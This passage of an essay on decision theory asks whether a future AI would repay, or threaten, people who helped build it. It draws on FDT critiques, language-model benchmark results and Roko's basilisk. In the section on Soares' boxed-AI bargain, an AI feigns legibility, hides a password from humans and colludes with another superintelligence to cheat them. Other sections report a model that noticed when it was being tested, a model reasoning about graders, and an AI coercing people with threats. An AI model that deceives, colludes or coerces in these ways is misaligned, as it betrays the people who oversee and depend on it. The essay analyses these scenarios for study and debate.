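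There is also reason to doubt that the Atlantis result concerns causation. Atlantis is just as improbable given the actual present as it is given a present in which the man clicks his fingers, so keeping them still doesn't make the city any likelier. Even if the result does concern causation, it doesn't support the claim that a future AI causes Mira to join. Her work leaves code, messages and memories, which are the records the AI uses to look her up, and they would all still exist if the AI kept its money.

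### Price and the agent's point of view

The philosopher Huw Price ties causation to an agent's standpoint. On his view, roughly, one event causes another if bringing about the first would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about the second. He compares causation to colour, which depends partly on the world and partly on the kind of creature looking at it. He thinks we see causes as coming before effects because we deliberate from the past towards the future.

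Ismael shows how much of this standpoint comes from physics. She treats an agent as a physical system that gathers information and uses it to move its body, and she doesn't assume that causation has a direction. A woman deciding whether to walk across a beach can expect footprints if she does, because entropy increases and disturbances leave traces. We call these later records the effects of her walk. No such records exist before the walk, so she has no earlier effect to aim for. On this account, the feeling that we can affect only the future follows from the way records form.

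Price's view is a problem for anyone who takes one box but denies any causal connection. If taking one box is an effective way to get the million, then by his test it causes the million to be there, and CDT, understood this way, would also recommend one-boxing. But calling the choice a backward cause in this sense adds no physical process beyond those already involved in the predictor studying the agent yesterday. Defenders of CDT will deny that taking one box is an effective way to get the million, so the original disagreement remains.

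It therefore matters what someone means by "backward causation". *Newcomb's Paradox Realized with Backward Causation* describes how a predictor in a classical universe could infallibly predict a player's choice and write the cheque before the player chooses. Despite the title, the method uses none of the exotic physics that might send information into the past.

### What physical backward causation would involve

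One example from exotic physics is a closed timelike curve, a path through space and time that returns to its starting point without ever going faster than light. Some solutions to Einstein's equations of general relativity contain such paths, but nobody has found one in nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses tachyons, hypothetical particles that travel faster than light. Some observers would see a tachyon going backward in time, so a signal made of tachyons might reach the past. Any physical backward causation also seems to require future events to be as real as past ones, since something that doesn't exist can't cause anything.

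The most serious proposals for backward causation concern quantum mechanics. Physicists can create a pair of entangled particles and measure them far apart. John Bell worked out how closely the results could match if each particle carried instructions from their common source, nothing travelled between them, and the choice of measurements was independent of the instructions. Experiments have exceeded that limit. On retrocausal readings, the last assumption fails because the later choice of measurement influences the state in which the particles leave the source. Nobody can use this to send a message into the past, since the results look random until someone compares them.

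These readings exist because the usual common-cause explanation fails for entangled particles. But it works for Mira and the AI, because the developers' plan and her understanding of it can fully explain any match between her forecast and the AI's choice. No experiment suggests that human forecasters do better than their evidence allows.

Max Black's 1956 "bilking argument" against backward causation helps to distinguish it from this kind of dependence. The argument starts from the assumption that a later event *A* causes an earlier event *B*. Once *B* has happened, somebody could prevent *A*. *B* would then have happened without *A*, so *A* can't have caused it. Defenders of backward causation reply that *A* may still cause *B* when nobody interferes, or that any attempt to interfere would fail.

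In the earlier test, a new owner prevents the later event by stopping the AI from paying Mira, and she still joins. If somebody had instead changed the developers' plan before she read it, both her forecast and the AI's later choice might have been different, because the plan is a common cause of both. Stopping the payment affects only what comes after it. We should expect this pattern if every cause comes before its effects.

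### Is "acausal" the name of a relation?

If the physical story contains only forward causes, "acausal dependence" might be something real or just a way of thinking about correlations. Fourny (2018), in *On the Importance of Correlations in Rational Choice*, builds on the philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy's work and stresses that correlation has no direction in time. If a present choice is correlated with a past act, the past act is equally correlated with the present choice. In his example, a baker hands a customer, Mary, a loaf before she pays, which puts her in the hitchhiker's position. She pays if she thinks her not paying would be correlated with his never having given her the loaf.

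Fourny is right that this doesn't conflict with physics, but the symmetry of correlation proves little. A falling barometer is correlated with a coming storm, but nobody can prevent the storm by jamming the needle, because jamming it breaks the correlation. An agent needs to know whether a correlation would survive her attempt to exploit it. Carlsmith imagines practising Newcomb's problem with toy money as often as he likes. He fakes one way and goes the other, or spins around with his eyes shut, and the opaque box always matches his choice. That would be good evidence of a robust connection. Mary could run a similar test by keeping her money while holding the loaf, and with a real baker she would probably leave with both.

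A robust connection rests on a fact about the world. Leslie says that besides his confidence that his double would throw a stone if he did, there is "the fact that, yes indeed, he would". He calls this "quasi-causing" and denies that it is true causation. A materialist can accept this fact without adding an influence that passes from one man to the other. The fact follows from the two men's physical make-up and the laws of nature, and it would hold even if neither of them had ever thought about it. "Acausal" means only that neither throw causes the other.

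The decision theories agree on what physically happens but disagree about whether to treat such a fact as a reason for acting. For EDT, the reason depends on what the agent knows. It disappears once the AI opens the records, even though opening them does not change the physical history behind Mira's forecast. EDT therefore needs only ordinary evidence, not a special acausal relation.

FDT needs more. Subjunctive dependence is supposed to hold whether or not the AI has opened the records, because the AI's decision procedure and Mira's forecast both depend on the same function. So for FDT, "acausal" has to name a relation in the world, and there has to be a fact about which physical systems compute which functions. It is easy to believe there is such a fact for two copies of a program, but it is less obvious for a programmer reading a training plan and a machine that will run twenty years later.

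## When do two physical systems count as making the same decision?

Under functional decision theory (FDT), Mira's forecast and the AI's choice can both depend on one function, the AI's decision procedure. A function here is an abstract rule that pairs inputs with outputs. Even with a complete physical description of a chip, including the voltage at every point, we couldn't tell which function the chip computes without a key, such as "a high voltage stands for 1 and a low voltage for 0".

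This doesn't trouble a materialist in the case of an ordinary computer, because the chip behaves the same way whichever key we use. But an FDT agent acts differently depending on whether another system computes the same function as she does, so if that depends on the key, what she should do also depends on the key.

### Two calculators

The philosopher William MacAskill makes this objection in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), using two calculators as an example. One is an ordinary calculator. The other comes from a foreign country and is identical except that it shows a minus sign when the ordinary one doesn't, and omits the sign when the ordinary one shows it. If we type 6288 + 1048 into both, the ordinary calculator displays 7336 and the foreign one displays −7336.

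Suppose a foreign calculator works like ours, except that it shows a minus sign where ours shows none, and none where ours shows one. If a minus sign means the same there as it does here, the foreign calculator adds the numbers and reverses the sign of the answer, so it computes a different function. If people there put a minus sign in front of positive numbers instead, the two calculators compute the same function and differ only in notation. The circuits and displays are the same under either interpretation. MacAskill concludes that there are just two physical processes here, and no deeper fact about whether they run the same algorithm.

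The same doubt applies to a predictor who simulates an agent on a computer. Under FDT, the agent should take one box if the computer runs her procedure and both if it runs something else, but which procedure it runs depends on the key used to interpret its physical states.

A defender of FDT could answer that we can learn what a system's output means from how people use it. If a foreign shopkeeper sees −7336 on the display and asks the customer for 7336 coins, the minus sign marks a positive number. Similarly, one result of the simulation leads the predictor to fill the box and another leads her to leave it empty, whatever the results look like on her screen. That is a physical fact about the predictor, and it matches the simulation's outputs to the agent's choices.

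This deals fairly well with the calculators, but MacAskill also points out that most accounts of physical computation say a system performs a computation if we can map its physical states onto the steps of that computation, and there can be a great many such mappings. Suppose part of the US economy happened to match the agent's procedure step for step. An FDT agent who imagined her procedure giving a different output would then have to imagine a different economy too, though the economy has nothing to do with her choice.

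We could rule out many accidental matches by requiring them to hold for other inputs too. A calculator passes this test, because pressing other keys gives other correct sums. But there is no agreed account of which matches count. A commenter who had seen a draft of MacAskill's critique concedes that the lack of an account is one of the main obstacles for FDT, but argues that we need one anyway. On a popular view of the mind, whether an animal is suffering depends on which computations its brain performs, which requires there to be a fact about which computations those are. Materialists who reject this view will not find the argument persuasive.

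### Similar procedures and different inputs

Mira's forecast will never be an exact copy of the AI's procedure, so FDT also has to deal with procedures that are only similar. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) describe a twin who runs "a close approximation" of the agent's algorithm. They acknowledge that a full version of FDT needs a notion of similarity between algorithms, which they leave to future work.

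An FDT agent needs the two programs to be similar in how they answer the question at hand, and whether they are is often what she is trying to find out. Similar code is neither sufficient nor necessary for this. Changing one "less than" sign to "greater than" may make a program do the opposite of what it did before in every case that matters, while two programs with no line in common can always agree.

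Even identical programs may give different answers if they receive different inputs. This affects MacAskill's best-known example, Bomb. The last person in the universe must take one of two open boxes. She can see a bomb in Left, which will burn her to death if she takes that box. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated her and put a bomb in Left only if the simulation took Right. The predictor, who makes one mistake in a trillion trillion cases, left a note predicting that she would take Right.

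Under both CDT and EDT, the agent should pay the $100. According to MacAskill, under FDT she should take Left and burn, because if her procedure's output were "Left", the simulation would have chosen Left too, and there would almost certainly be no bomb. He thinks this violates the basic principle that someone who is certain of each option's outcome should take the best one. The commenter compares the agent to a gambler who has lost a bet at excellent odds. Taking Left was the better policy before the prediction, since it saves $100 in all but one case in a trillion trillion. Their dispute is the same as the one over whether an AI should pay for an existence it already has.

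Another commenter points out that MacAskill doesn't say what the simulated agent saw. If it saw no bomb in Left, it faced an easier question than the real agent. The simulated agent would take Left to save $100, so a bomb in the real box must result from a rare error, and even an updateless agent can take Right. FDT recommends Left only if the simulated agent saw a bomb too, because only then were both agents answering the same question.

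### Predictors that don't reason about the agent

Yudkowsky and Soares allow the predictor's representation of the agent to be a simulation, a mental picture or notes on scratch paper, and they hold that errors in it weaken the dependence without removing it. But MacAskill points out that a predictor can be accurate without any such representation. If Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, she could just ask where the agent comes from. Or she could paint the transparent box green, knowing that the agent can't resist green.

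FDT seems to treat these links as mere correlations and to recommend taking both boxes. MacAskill thinks most ways of predicting people rely on such links, so FDT would recommend two-boxing in most versions of Newcomb's problem, although recommending one-boxing was supposed to be one of its attractions.

He also argues that FDT's advice would change too abruptly. Suppose a physical condition, like the smoking lesion, both inclines people to take one box and causes money to appear in the opaque box. FDT tells the agent to take both boxes. Now suppose the condition works through a person, who checks whether the agent has it and, if so, puts the money in. FDT now seems to recommend one-boxing because there is a predictor, although the agent's choice is as good a guide to the money as before. We can imagine intermediate cases, where the person only half understands the task or where the condition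 itself gradually becomes more like a mind. FDT's advice switches somewhere among these cases, though neighbouring cases are physically almost the same.

The AI researcher Abram Demski suggested to MacAskill that a defender of FDT could take both boxes against crude predictors. That would be consistent, but MacAskill replies that the appeal of one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked. The commenter who had seen his draft suggests that some dependence may remain even in the Scottish case, because perhaps 10% of Scots grew up with a fairy tale that affects how they and the agent reason about boxes. If she had reasoned differently, they might have too, but they may be too few to change what the predictor expects of Scots.

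The commenter points out that any theory of expected value has abrupt changes like this one. An option worth 0.999 loses to an option worth 1, and a tiny change can reverse the order. This reply works best if dependence comes in degrees. Let *d* be the agent's probability that the contents of the opaque box depend on her procedure's output. With the usual prizes, one-boxing is better when *d* is above 0.001, the same threshold as for the copied programs. Near that threshold, the two options are worth almost the same, so she loses very little by choosing the wrong one.

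But the reply doesn't explain why *d* should rise as the condition becomes more like a mind. MacAskill could accept that the change is gradual and still ask why anyone should care whether the money comes through a person.

### Dependence as part of the agent's model

One answer is that *d* measures the agent's own uncertainty, so dependence is part of her model of the world. The commenter suggests treating logical counterfactuals as "subjective objects", and notes that Bayesians already accept that reasonable people can start with different probabilities. Yudkowsky and Soares are at least sympathetic to this view. They take no position on what computations ultimately are, and they compare the scenarios an FDT agent imagines to notes on scratch paper that she uses to choose and then throws away.

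This suits a materialist, since the labels no longer have to come from physics. But it leaves open what makes one agent's model better than another's. Suppose the AI's model includes an arrow from its decision procedure to Mira's forecast, but Mira made the forecast by tossing a coin. Repaying her is then a waste of money, even if the AI sincerely believes in the arrow. So a useful model has to reflect something about how Mira actually reached her forecast.

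A similar demand applies to causal models. Agents can meet it by experiment, and the commenter thinks they could learn about dependence the same way. If a robot repeatedly played the prisoner's dilemma against an exact simulation of itself, it might learn that it controls the simulation more easily than it would learn that the two run on separate computers. That is plausible for a robot that plays many rounds, but Mira's forecast and the AI's choice will each happen only once.

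### "If this program had answered differently"

Suppose the AI's procedure outputs "repay" when the input is "Mira helped". Under FDT, the AI must still ask what would have happened if the procedure had output "refuse".

We can suppose that an ordinary event, such as Mira missing her bus, went differently by imagining a small change to what actually happened. We can't do this for a fixed program giving a different output on the same input. If we edit the code, we are talking about a different program, and if we imagine a fault in the chip, the chip is no longer running the program correctly. Supposing a different output is logically contradictory, and philosophers disagree about what would follow from it.

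Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal, and his 2018 review, *On Functional Decision Theory*, raises three worries about such suppositions. The first comes from proof by contradiction. Mathematicians suppose that there is a largest prime, derive a contradiction and conclude that there isn't one. They accept whatever follows from the supposition, and in standard logic everything follows from a contradiction. If FDT's suppositions work like this, then any claim at all would be true if the agent's procedure output "two boxes", including that the opaque box is empty and that it holds a million dollars.

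His second worry is about probability. While imagining the different output, the agent presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic, but basic arithmetic may imply that her procedure doesn't give that output. She would then be certain of contradictory claims, which the standard rules of probability forbid.

The third worry is how general the supposition is. Missing a bus happens at one place and time, but a procedure gives the same output wherever it runs. If the AI imagines refusing Mira, should it also imagine breaking its contract with the electricity company, a different problem to which it applies the same theory? If so, it might repay Mira only because of the benefits of keeping that contract.

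MacAskill adds that a world where 6288 + 1048 isn't 7336 would be unrecognisable. The laws of physics rely on arithmetic, so he pictures it without atoms. Imagining such a world doesn't help someone choose between boxes.

Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of logical dependence the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT. Ideally, they would use an operation that takes any logical statement and gives the probabilities that would hold if it were true. They don't know how to define one, so they assume that the agent already has a correct diagram of what depends on what.

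They also consider a workaround in which the agent asks what would happen if she used a different procedure. That supposition is not contradictory, but the predictor studied her actual procedure. To get the right answer, she would have to imagine the predictor treating her actual procedure as if it had behaved like the other one, which brings back the impossible supposition. They regard the difficulty as technical, because people often notice that someone is predicting them and reason sensibly about it.

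Schwarz questions why FDT needs an impossible supposition. The agent could instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who takes one box, which involves no contradiction because such agents exist. For Mira, this becomes a question about ordinary causes: if the developers had built the kind of AI that refuses, would the evidence available to Mira have been different, and would she have noticed? A materialist can make sense of that question, but this approach loses some of what FDT was meant to provide. If distant aliens independently invented the agent's decision procedure, supposing that the agent is of a different kind gives no reason to suppose that the aliens are too.

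The commenter on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* describes some partial solutions, including logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them. It helps with Schwarz's second worry because the agent no longer has to be certain of everything that her beliefs imply. So far, however, it has produced only something closer to EDT's "given that I do this", which matches FDT in some problems and not in others. An agent also has to learn a good deal of mathematics to see how her procedure is connected to a predictor's, and in doing so she may learn what her own procedure will output, in which case the alternatives look impossible again.

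Another proposal, modal UDT, is a version of updateless decision theory for simple formal settings. Roughly, an output counts as possible if the agent can't prove that she won't give it. She can therefore compare several possible outputs even though she is a fixed program that will give only one.

The commenter also suggests describing the problem as a game tree, a diagram of every possible sequence of events, and picking the policy with the best average result, calculated from the start of the tree. This avoids impossible suppositions because the tree has a branch for each policy. But whoever draws the tree for Mira's case must decide in advance how much her forecast varies with the AI's policy.

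The commenter suspects CDT can't avoid the issue either, because if the universe is at bottom a mathematical object, then "if I had taken one box" is also a supposition about mathematics. Another commenter disagrees, because we can imagine changing a physical system's state at one moment and then use the unchanged laws to work out what follows. That seems right, and it is an advantage CDT still has.

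None of these proposals has ended the argument. In July 2026, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* described the debate over FDT as an impasse, with neither side willing to give up its intuitions.

### EDT and the choice of prior

EDT avoids most of this because it needs only correlations. Once an EDT agent has seen that the foreign calculator displays −7336 whenever ours displays 7336, she can predict one display from the other without deciding what the minus sign means. In the Scottish case, if her own choice is still evidence about the box after she has taken her nationality into account, she acts on that evidence, and otherwise she doesn't.

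EDT's difficulty is that the strength of a correlation depends on the agent's prior, the probabilities she starts with, including those of her own acts. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with an agent who can take either $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray strikes her brain and makes her do the opposite of what she otherwise would, and she then needs a $1,000 check-up.

Suppose the chance of a ray is one in a million. If the agent thinks she is equally likely to choose either amount, taking the $100 gives her no evidence about cosmic rays, so she takes it. But suppose she is almost certain she will choose the $1, and gives herself only a one-in-ten-million chance of choosing the $100 without a ray. Given that she takes the $100, a ray is about 91% likely, and her expected loss is about $809. An EDT agent with this prior therefore takes the $1, which seems to confirm her belief about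 herself. The second prior is very odd, but EDT allows it. CDT and FDT agents take the $100 with either prior.

Two agents can also disagree about the correlation between them. Exact copies share the same prior and evidence, so they will make the same estimate, but Mira and the AI share neither. In the earlier model, where repaying Mira costs a tenth of what her help is worth, repaying is the better policy only if she trusts refusers less than 90% as often as repayers. Suppose Mira believes that she would trust 60% of repayers and 50% of refusers, a ratio of 83%. An AI that has studied many human forecasters, but hasn't yet looked up what Mira did, might put the figures at 58% and 54%, a ratio of 93%. The AI decides whether to repay, and by its estimate repaying is the worse policy, even though it is the better one by Mira's.

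Mira and the AI can disagree without either having made a mistake. In many areas, people with different priors come to agree as evidence accumulates, but Mira can't wait for that. She needs to predict how good a predictor the AI will think she was. If dependence is part of an agent's model, functional decision theory (FDT) has the same difficulty, because Mira and the AI may model the dependence between the same two events differently.

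### What kind of thing is a human guess?

If the AI's decision about Mira comes down to a short calculation, such as whether help worth 100 justifies a reward of 10, she can do that calculation herself. FDT's defenders point out that coordination requires two minds to match only in the part that handles the decision. Two strangers may reach the same conclusion about a simple bargain even if their minds differ in other ways. In that sense, Mira would be running the AI's procedure when she does the calculation.

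But a superintelligence that did this calculation would probably take it further. It might consider the ten volunteers who were waiting to take Mira's place, or something no human has thought of. Mira would then have done only the first step of a much longer calculation, which could end with a different answer. She might also have done her short calculation, and helped, even if the developers had been building a machine that doesn't reason this way at all.

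Mira could instead rely on a summary. Suppose the developers test early versions of the AI and find that these versions reward past helpers in 95 of 100 trials, and Mira reads the report. She doesn't run the procedure herself, but the figure comes from running earlier versions of it, and would probably have been lower if the training had been producing refusers. This resembles the notes on scratch paper that Yudkowsky and Soares allow. How much the report matters under FDT depends on how similar the finished AI is to the versions in the trials, and FDT still has no measure of similarity.

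Mira may guess what the AI will do from general impressions, such as a belief, drawn from stories she has read, that intelligent beings pay their debts or that machines are ruthless. She is then like the predictor who only asks whether someone is Scottish. Her guess may be correct, but it is neither a run nor a summary, because she didn't reach it by following the AI's reasoning or by studying anything that reflects it. On the usual reading of FDT, the AI should treat such a guess as fixed when it weighs its options, and if it has nothing else to gain by repaying her, it will keep its money.

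## Can anyone predict a future AI well enough for its choice to matter?

A forecaster can be right most of the time and still give an AI no reason to repay her. Suppose Mira expects repayment from every AI she might help to build, and 90 out of 100 would repay her. Her forecasts are 90% accurate, but she would help an AI even if it were going to refuse, so it would gain by refusing.

The AI's decision depends on whether Mira would have made a different forecast if the AI had been going to refuse. The table compares three forecasters, using the earlier values of 100 for her help and 10 for the reward.

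| Forecaster | Trusts repayers | Trusts refusers | Accuracy | Value of repaying | Value of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts every AI | 100% | 100% | 90% | 90 | 100 |
| Trusts no AI | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Can tell them apart, a little | 60% | 40% | 60% | 54 | 40 |

The forecaster who is right only 60% of the time is the only one who gives the AI a reason to repay.

The same is true in the older puzzles. In Newcomb's problem, an FDT agent would take both boxes if the opaque box contained the million for everyone. In a prisoner's dilemma against a rock with "cooperate" painted on it, she would defect, because the rock's move doesn't depend on her choice.

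### A bargain with a boxed AI

Nate Soares used these two examples in 2022 to argue that a sophisticated decision theory won't by itself make a superintelligence share the universe with us. He imagines an AI in a locked box that wants only to make paperclips. A person with the key offers to let it out in return for half the universe. Soares thinks a real superintelligence would manipulate her or break out, but he sets this aside to examine the bargain.

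She reads the AI's code, doesn't fully understand it, and guesses there is a 50% chance it will keep its word. That gives her a quarter of the universe on average, which is more than she expects from the next AI somebody builds, so she opens the box. This may be a reasonable bet, but she would also have released an AI that was going to betray her, because it would have looked the same to her. Once the AI is free, it can work this out, so it keeps everything and makes twice as many paperclips as it would have by keeping its word.

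An AI that meant to keep the bargain would have good reason to make its mind easy to read. Soares argues that an AI has an even stronger reason to seem easy to read while planning to cheat. It could also hide a password in a part of its mind that humans can't follow. Another superintelligence could find the password, which would show that it understood the AI well enough to detect a betrayal. The AI could then cooperate with that superintelligence and cheat the humans.

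In Mira's case, this means the AI can do better than repaying everyone who helped. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that she reads the page of the training plan that settles whether the AI will repay her. If she reads it, her forecast is always right. Otherwise, it is no better than a coin toss. Overall, she trusts 55% of repayers and 45% of refusers, so always repaying is worth 49.5 to the AI and always refusing is worth 45. But the records may show whether she read that page. If the AI repays her only when she did, it gets 54.

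So even if people are better than chance at telling trustworthy AIs from treacherous ones, that may not help Mira. Soares thinks what matters is whether Mira's decision depended on what one particular AI, with its code held fixed, would do.

Making Mira rich might take only a tiny share of a superintelligence's resources, and the smaller the share, the less accurately she has to tell repayers from refusers. Soares considers someone who asks for a single star system, which he puts at about 10⁻²⁴ of the resources within reach. Refusing would then be the better policy only if the AI were extraordinarily sure that her decision didn't depend on its choice. He guesses that it could be that sure, since this takes only about as much evidence as 80 coin tosses, and it could study her brain or notice that she never found the password. That may be enough evidence about what she knew. But if the AI has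 any doubt about what it means for one decision to depend on another, which nobody has yet defined, studying her brain might not remove it.

Soares also accepts that an AI might cooperate with the rock if most of the agents it expected to meet would punish it for defecting, but he doubts the universe contains many such agents. One commenter saw some hope in an AI so updateless that it reasoned as if it didn't know which agent it was or what it valued. Such an AI might give something to everybody, whether or not they had predicted it. Another commenter replied that an AI that already knows its values would have no incentive to start reasoning this way.

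The bargain may also be unnecessary. Soares argues that anyone who could verify that an AI would keep a useful bargain could more easily build an AI that does the useful thing unconditionally. For Mira's project, that would mean building an AI that rewards its builders by design.

### What would have to link them

The person with the key at least has the AI's code, whereas Mira only has a plan for an AI that doesn't exist. She also can't assume that competition will produce an AI with the right decision theory. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that an acausal decision theory can maximise expected utility by its own standard without helping the agents who use it gain resources.

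A commenter on Carlsmith's essay about controlling the past gives a more general reason for doubt. The commenter argues that CDT works well as long as nobody can predict the agent in the relevant way, and that whether anybody can is an empirical question. The commenter expects CDT to be adequate except in special arrangements, such as when somebody deliberately copies a program. In the First World War, for example, nobody could have built a soldier's deterministic twin, and most of decision theory didn't exist yet. Advertisers who know a great deal about their users may come closer to real prediction.

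Carlsmith replied that he had mainly wanted to know whether trying to control the past ever makes sense, even in unrealistic cases, and that he had no strong view about how often such cases arise. But what matters for Mira is how often they arise. Anyone who tells her that the AI's choice bears on her decision should be able to say what connects the two, such as a training plan she has read and understood.

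Such a connection may be possible, partly because Mira doesn't have to predict everything the AI does. In *notes on can you control the past*, Soares describes a predictor who can't foresee what someone will draw but easily foresees whether she will take one box. The drawing may depend on the wind on her face or her latest train of thought, but she can treat the boxes as a simple, abstract problem and keep such details out of her decision. An AI could treat repayment the same way, which would make its choice easier to foresee.

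Developers can also study an AI's predecessors far more closely than the driver can study the hitchhiker. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports tests of the model's behaviour, its written reasoning and the activity inside its network, along with results from outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute. The company found that the model's written reasoning was a good reflection of what it then did.

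Developers could train some models to repay helpers and others to refuse, then test whether forecasters can tell them apart. This would measure the two probabilities that determine whether repaying is the AI's better policy, though only for the models tested.

Later AI systems might be much better than people at predicting what an AI will do. Someone deciding in 2045 whether to release a finished AI could ask another AI to read its code. But she would have to trust the second AI, and it might have its own reasons to want the first one released. Mira has to decide tonight, so she can use only the systems that exist now.

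### Systems that defy prediction

A system can be built to falsify any prediction it sees. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box with a red light and a green light. If someone feeds it the prediction that it will flash green, it flashes red, and if the prediction is red, it flashes green. A simple deterministic program can do this. Even a predictor with unlimited time and computing power will be wrong if it has to show the box its prediction, because the prediction helps to cause what the box does.

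This seems to conflict with determinism. If the past fixes the future, someone who knew enough about the past should be able to predict which light will flash. Ismael answers that only the total state of the world fixes what happens next. However long a list of past events is, Newton's laws allow a world in which all of them happened, along with something else that changed the outcome. A predictor inside the world can keep adding to its list but can never establish that the list is complete.

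Mira's AI will know what she predicted, because it can see whether she helped. Even without records, it might work out her forecast by simulating her, as a device does in Michael Scriven's older version of the puzzle. If the AI did the opposite of whatever she forecast, she could never be right about it. But a CDT AI with nothing further to gain refuses no matter what she forecasts, so she can be right by predicting a refusal. She can also be right about an AI that rewards people who trusted it. Ismael's box rules out a predictor that always succeeds, but an AI that needed people's trust to exist would have no reason to behave like the box.

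### What language models do now

In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues released a dataset for testing how language models reason about Newcomb-like problems. Some questions test whether a model can work out what CDT and EDT recommend, and others test which recommendation it favours. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) credits this work with first showing that more capable models tend to favour EDT.

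Anthropic found the same trend among its Claude models when it tested Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026. The results lay almost on a straight line, according to the forum post *Opus 4.7 Part 1 The Model Card*. But when someone asks Opus 4.7 directly whether it endorses EDT, it answers no. According to a comment in the post, EDT and FDT agree on almost every question in the dataset, so the trend could equally be towards FDT.

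Emery Cooper, who worked on the dataset, looked at 17 questions on which Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with EDT. EDT and FDT give the same answer to 13 of them, so there the model departed from both. Cooper left out another 16 responses because the questions also measured something else. One of those questions asks whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer after noticing that a program will train an agent to behave more in line with CDT than EDT. Opus 4.7 said no all four times. This counts as a CDT answer, but a model that favoured EDT might also think that no warning was needed.

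Even a clear preference for EDT wouldn't help Mira, because an EDT agent that has read the records keeps its money. Only a few of the dataset's questions, such as versions of Parfit's hitchhiker and counterfactual mugging, distinguish ordinary EDT from updateless theories. A model could therefore get a very high EDT score and still refuse to repay her. There are tentative plans to add more questions that measure updatelessness.

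Kundu and colleagues tested choices in games instead of opinions about theories. They gave nine models a one-off prisoner's dilemma and told each model how similar the other player was to it, on a scale from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. They collected ten answers for each setting. When they didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time.

| Model | Cooperation as the similarity score rises |
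|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | Switches sharply from never to always |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | Rises gradually from never to always |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | Rises from never to always |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Reaches 70% at a score of 80%, then falls to zero |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Never cooperates |
| GPT-4o | Mixes both choices throughout, cooperating slightly more at high scores |

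The six models that went from never cooperating to always cooperating reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. As the score rose, their written reasoning became more like Hofstadter's superrationality, and they mostly presented cooperation as the best way to serve their own interests. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker it couldn't affect, and it defected even at 100%.

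The models were much worse at judging whether a score meant anything. In some trials, Kundu and colleagues told them that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, which don't help predict another player's choice. Only DeepSeek and Gemma recognised such scores as noise, but when the score reached 100%, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%. Three models also cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Participants in Naito and Shirado's study similarly gave up a dollar because of a label.

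Today's models might therefore repay someone a prompt describes as an excellent predictor, even if she isn't one. This may change, since Kundu and colleagues expect that future models could examine such claims more critically. Such a model would be more likely to notice that Mira had been guessing.

There are other reasons not to rely on what models choose in tests. A model loses nothing by answering that it would repay a helper, and if its developers retrain it whenever it answers otherwise, it may learn only to give the answer they want. Anthropic found some signs that Opus 4.8 could detect when it was being tested, and that it tended to reason about how graders would score its output. The effects on its behaviour appeared modest, but Anthropic thinks these trends are worth watching. After incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, the company also acknowledged "increased uncertainty", which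 it discussed in its August 2026 Risk Report. Even an honest answer would describe only the model that gave it. The AI of 2046 will have had different training, and the nine models of 2026 already give different answers about a single game.

### When possible AIs want opposite things

Mira may also have to consider more than one future AI. Suppose AI A would reward her for joining the project, and AI B would reward her for staying at home, perhaps because her work would have delayed AI B's construction. Joining makes her worse off by 5, before any reward. In the table, each percentage is the chance that the AI exists and rewards her.

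| Case | Expected reward from A for joining | Expected reward from B for staying | Advantage of joining, before its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chances and rewards | 10% × 20 = 2 | 10% × 20 = 2 | 0 |
| A is likelier | 40% × 20 = 8 | 10% × 20 = 2 | 6 |
| B offers more | 10% × 20 = 2 | 10% × 80 = 8 | −6 |

In the first case the incentives cancel, and Mira stays at home because she would lose 5 by joining and gain nothing. In the second case she should join, and in the third she has even more reason to stay at home than in the first.

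Incentives don't cancel just because Mira can imagine an opposite demand for each one. She has evidence that people are trying to build A, and she may have none that anybody is trying to build B. An AI also gives her no incentive if her forecast doesn't depend on what it will choose.

Opposed demands don't always make doing nothing the best choice. Suppose A rewards people who work on A, B rewards people who work on B, and Mira has time for only one project. If each AI has a 40% chance of existing and giving her a reward worth 20, her expected reward from either project is 8, which is more than the 5 she gives up to work on it. The offers give her no reason to prefer one project to the other, but either is better than doing nothing. If A wanted her evenings and B wanted only a small donation, she might be able to satisfy both.

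When the rewards are enormous, tiny differences in the chances can change the result of the calculation. If A and B each offered Mira 10,000,000, a difference of one in a million between their chances would be worth 10, twice what she loses by joining. She can't estimate the chances that precisely, so she wouldn't know which AI the difference favoured.

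## Could a future AI threaten people into building it?

So far, Mira's AI has only offered a reward. A threat might motivate people just as well with fewer resources, because the AI would have to act only against those who refuse, instead of rewarding everyone who helps. If everyone gave in, it would never have to carry out the threat.

The best-known example is Roko's basilisk. In July 2010, a user called Roko posted the argument on LessWrong, a forum founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later co-wrote the paper on FDT. A basilisk is a mythical reptile that kills with a glance, and the name caught on because hearing the argument supposedly put people in danger.

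### Roko's argument

Yudkowsky had proposed that a powerful AI should pursue humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought about it for longer. Roko argued that an AI with this admirable goal might do something terrible:

1. A benevolent AI could prevent a great deal of death and suffering, so by its own values it should exist as soon as possible.
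2. More people would pay for the work needed to bring it about safely if they expected the AI to punish them for holding back.
3. The AI can't send them a warning, but some of them can work out what it would do. For those people, a policy of punishing is already a threat.
4. The AI adds up benefits and harms, and the benefit of arriving earlier outweighs the harm to the people it punishes, so it adopts the policy.
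5. People who foresee this give all they can.

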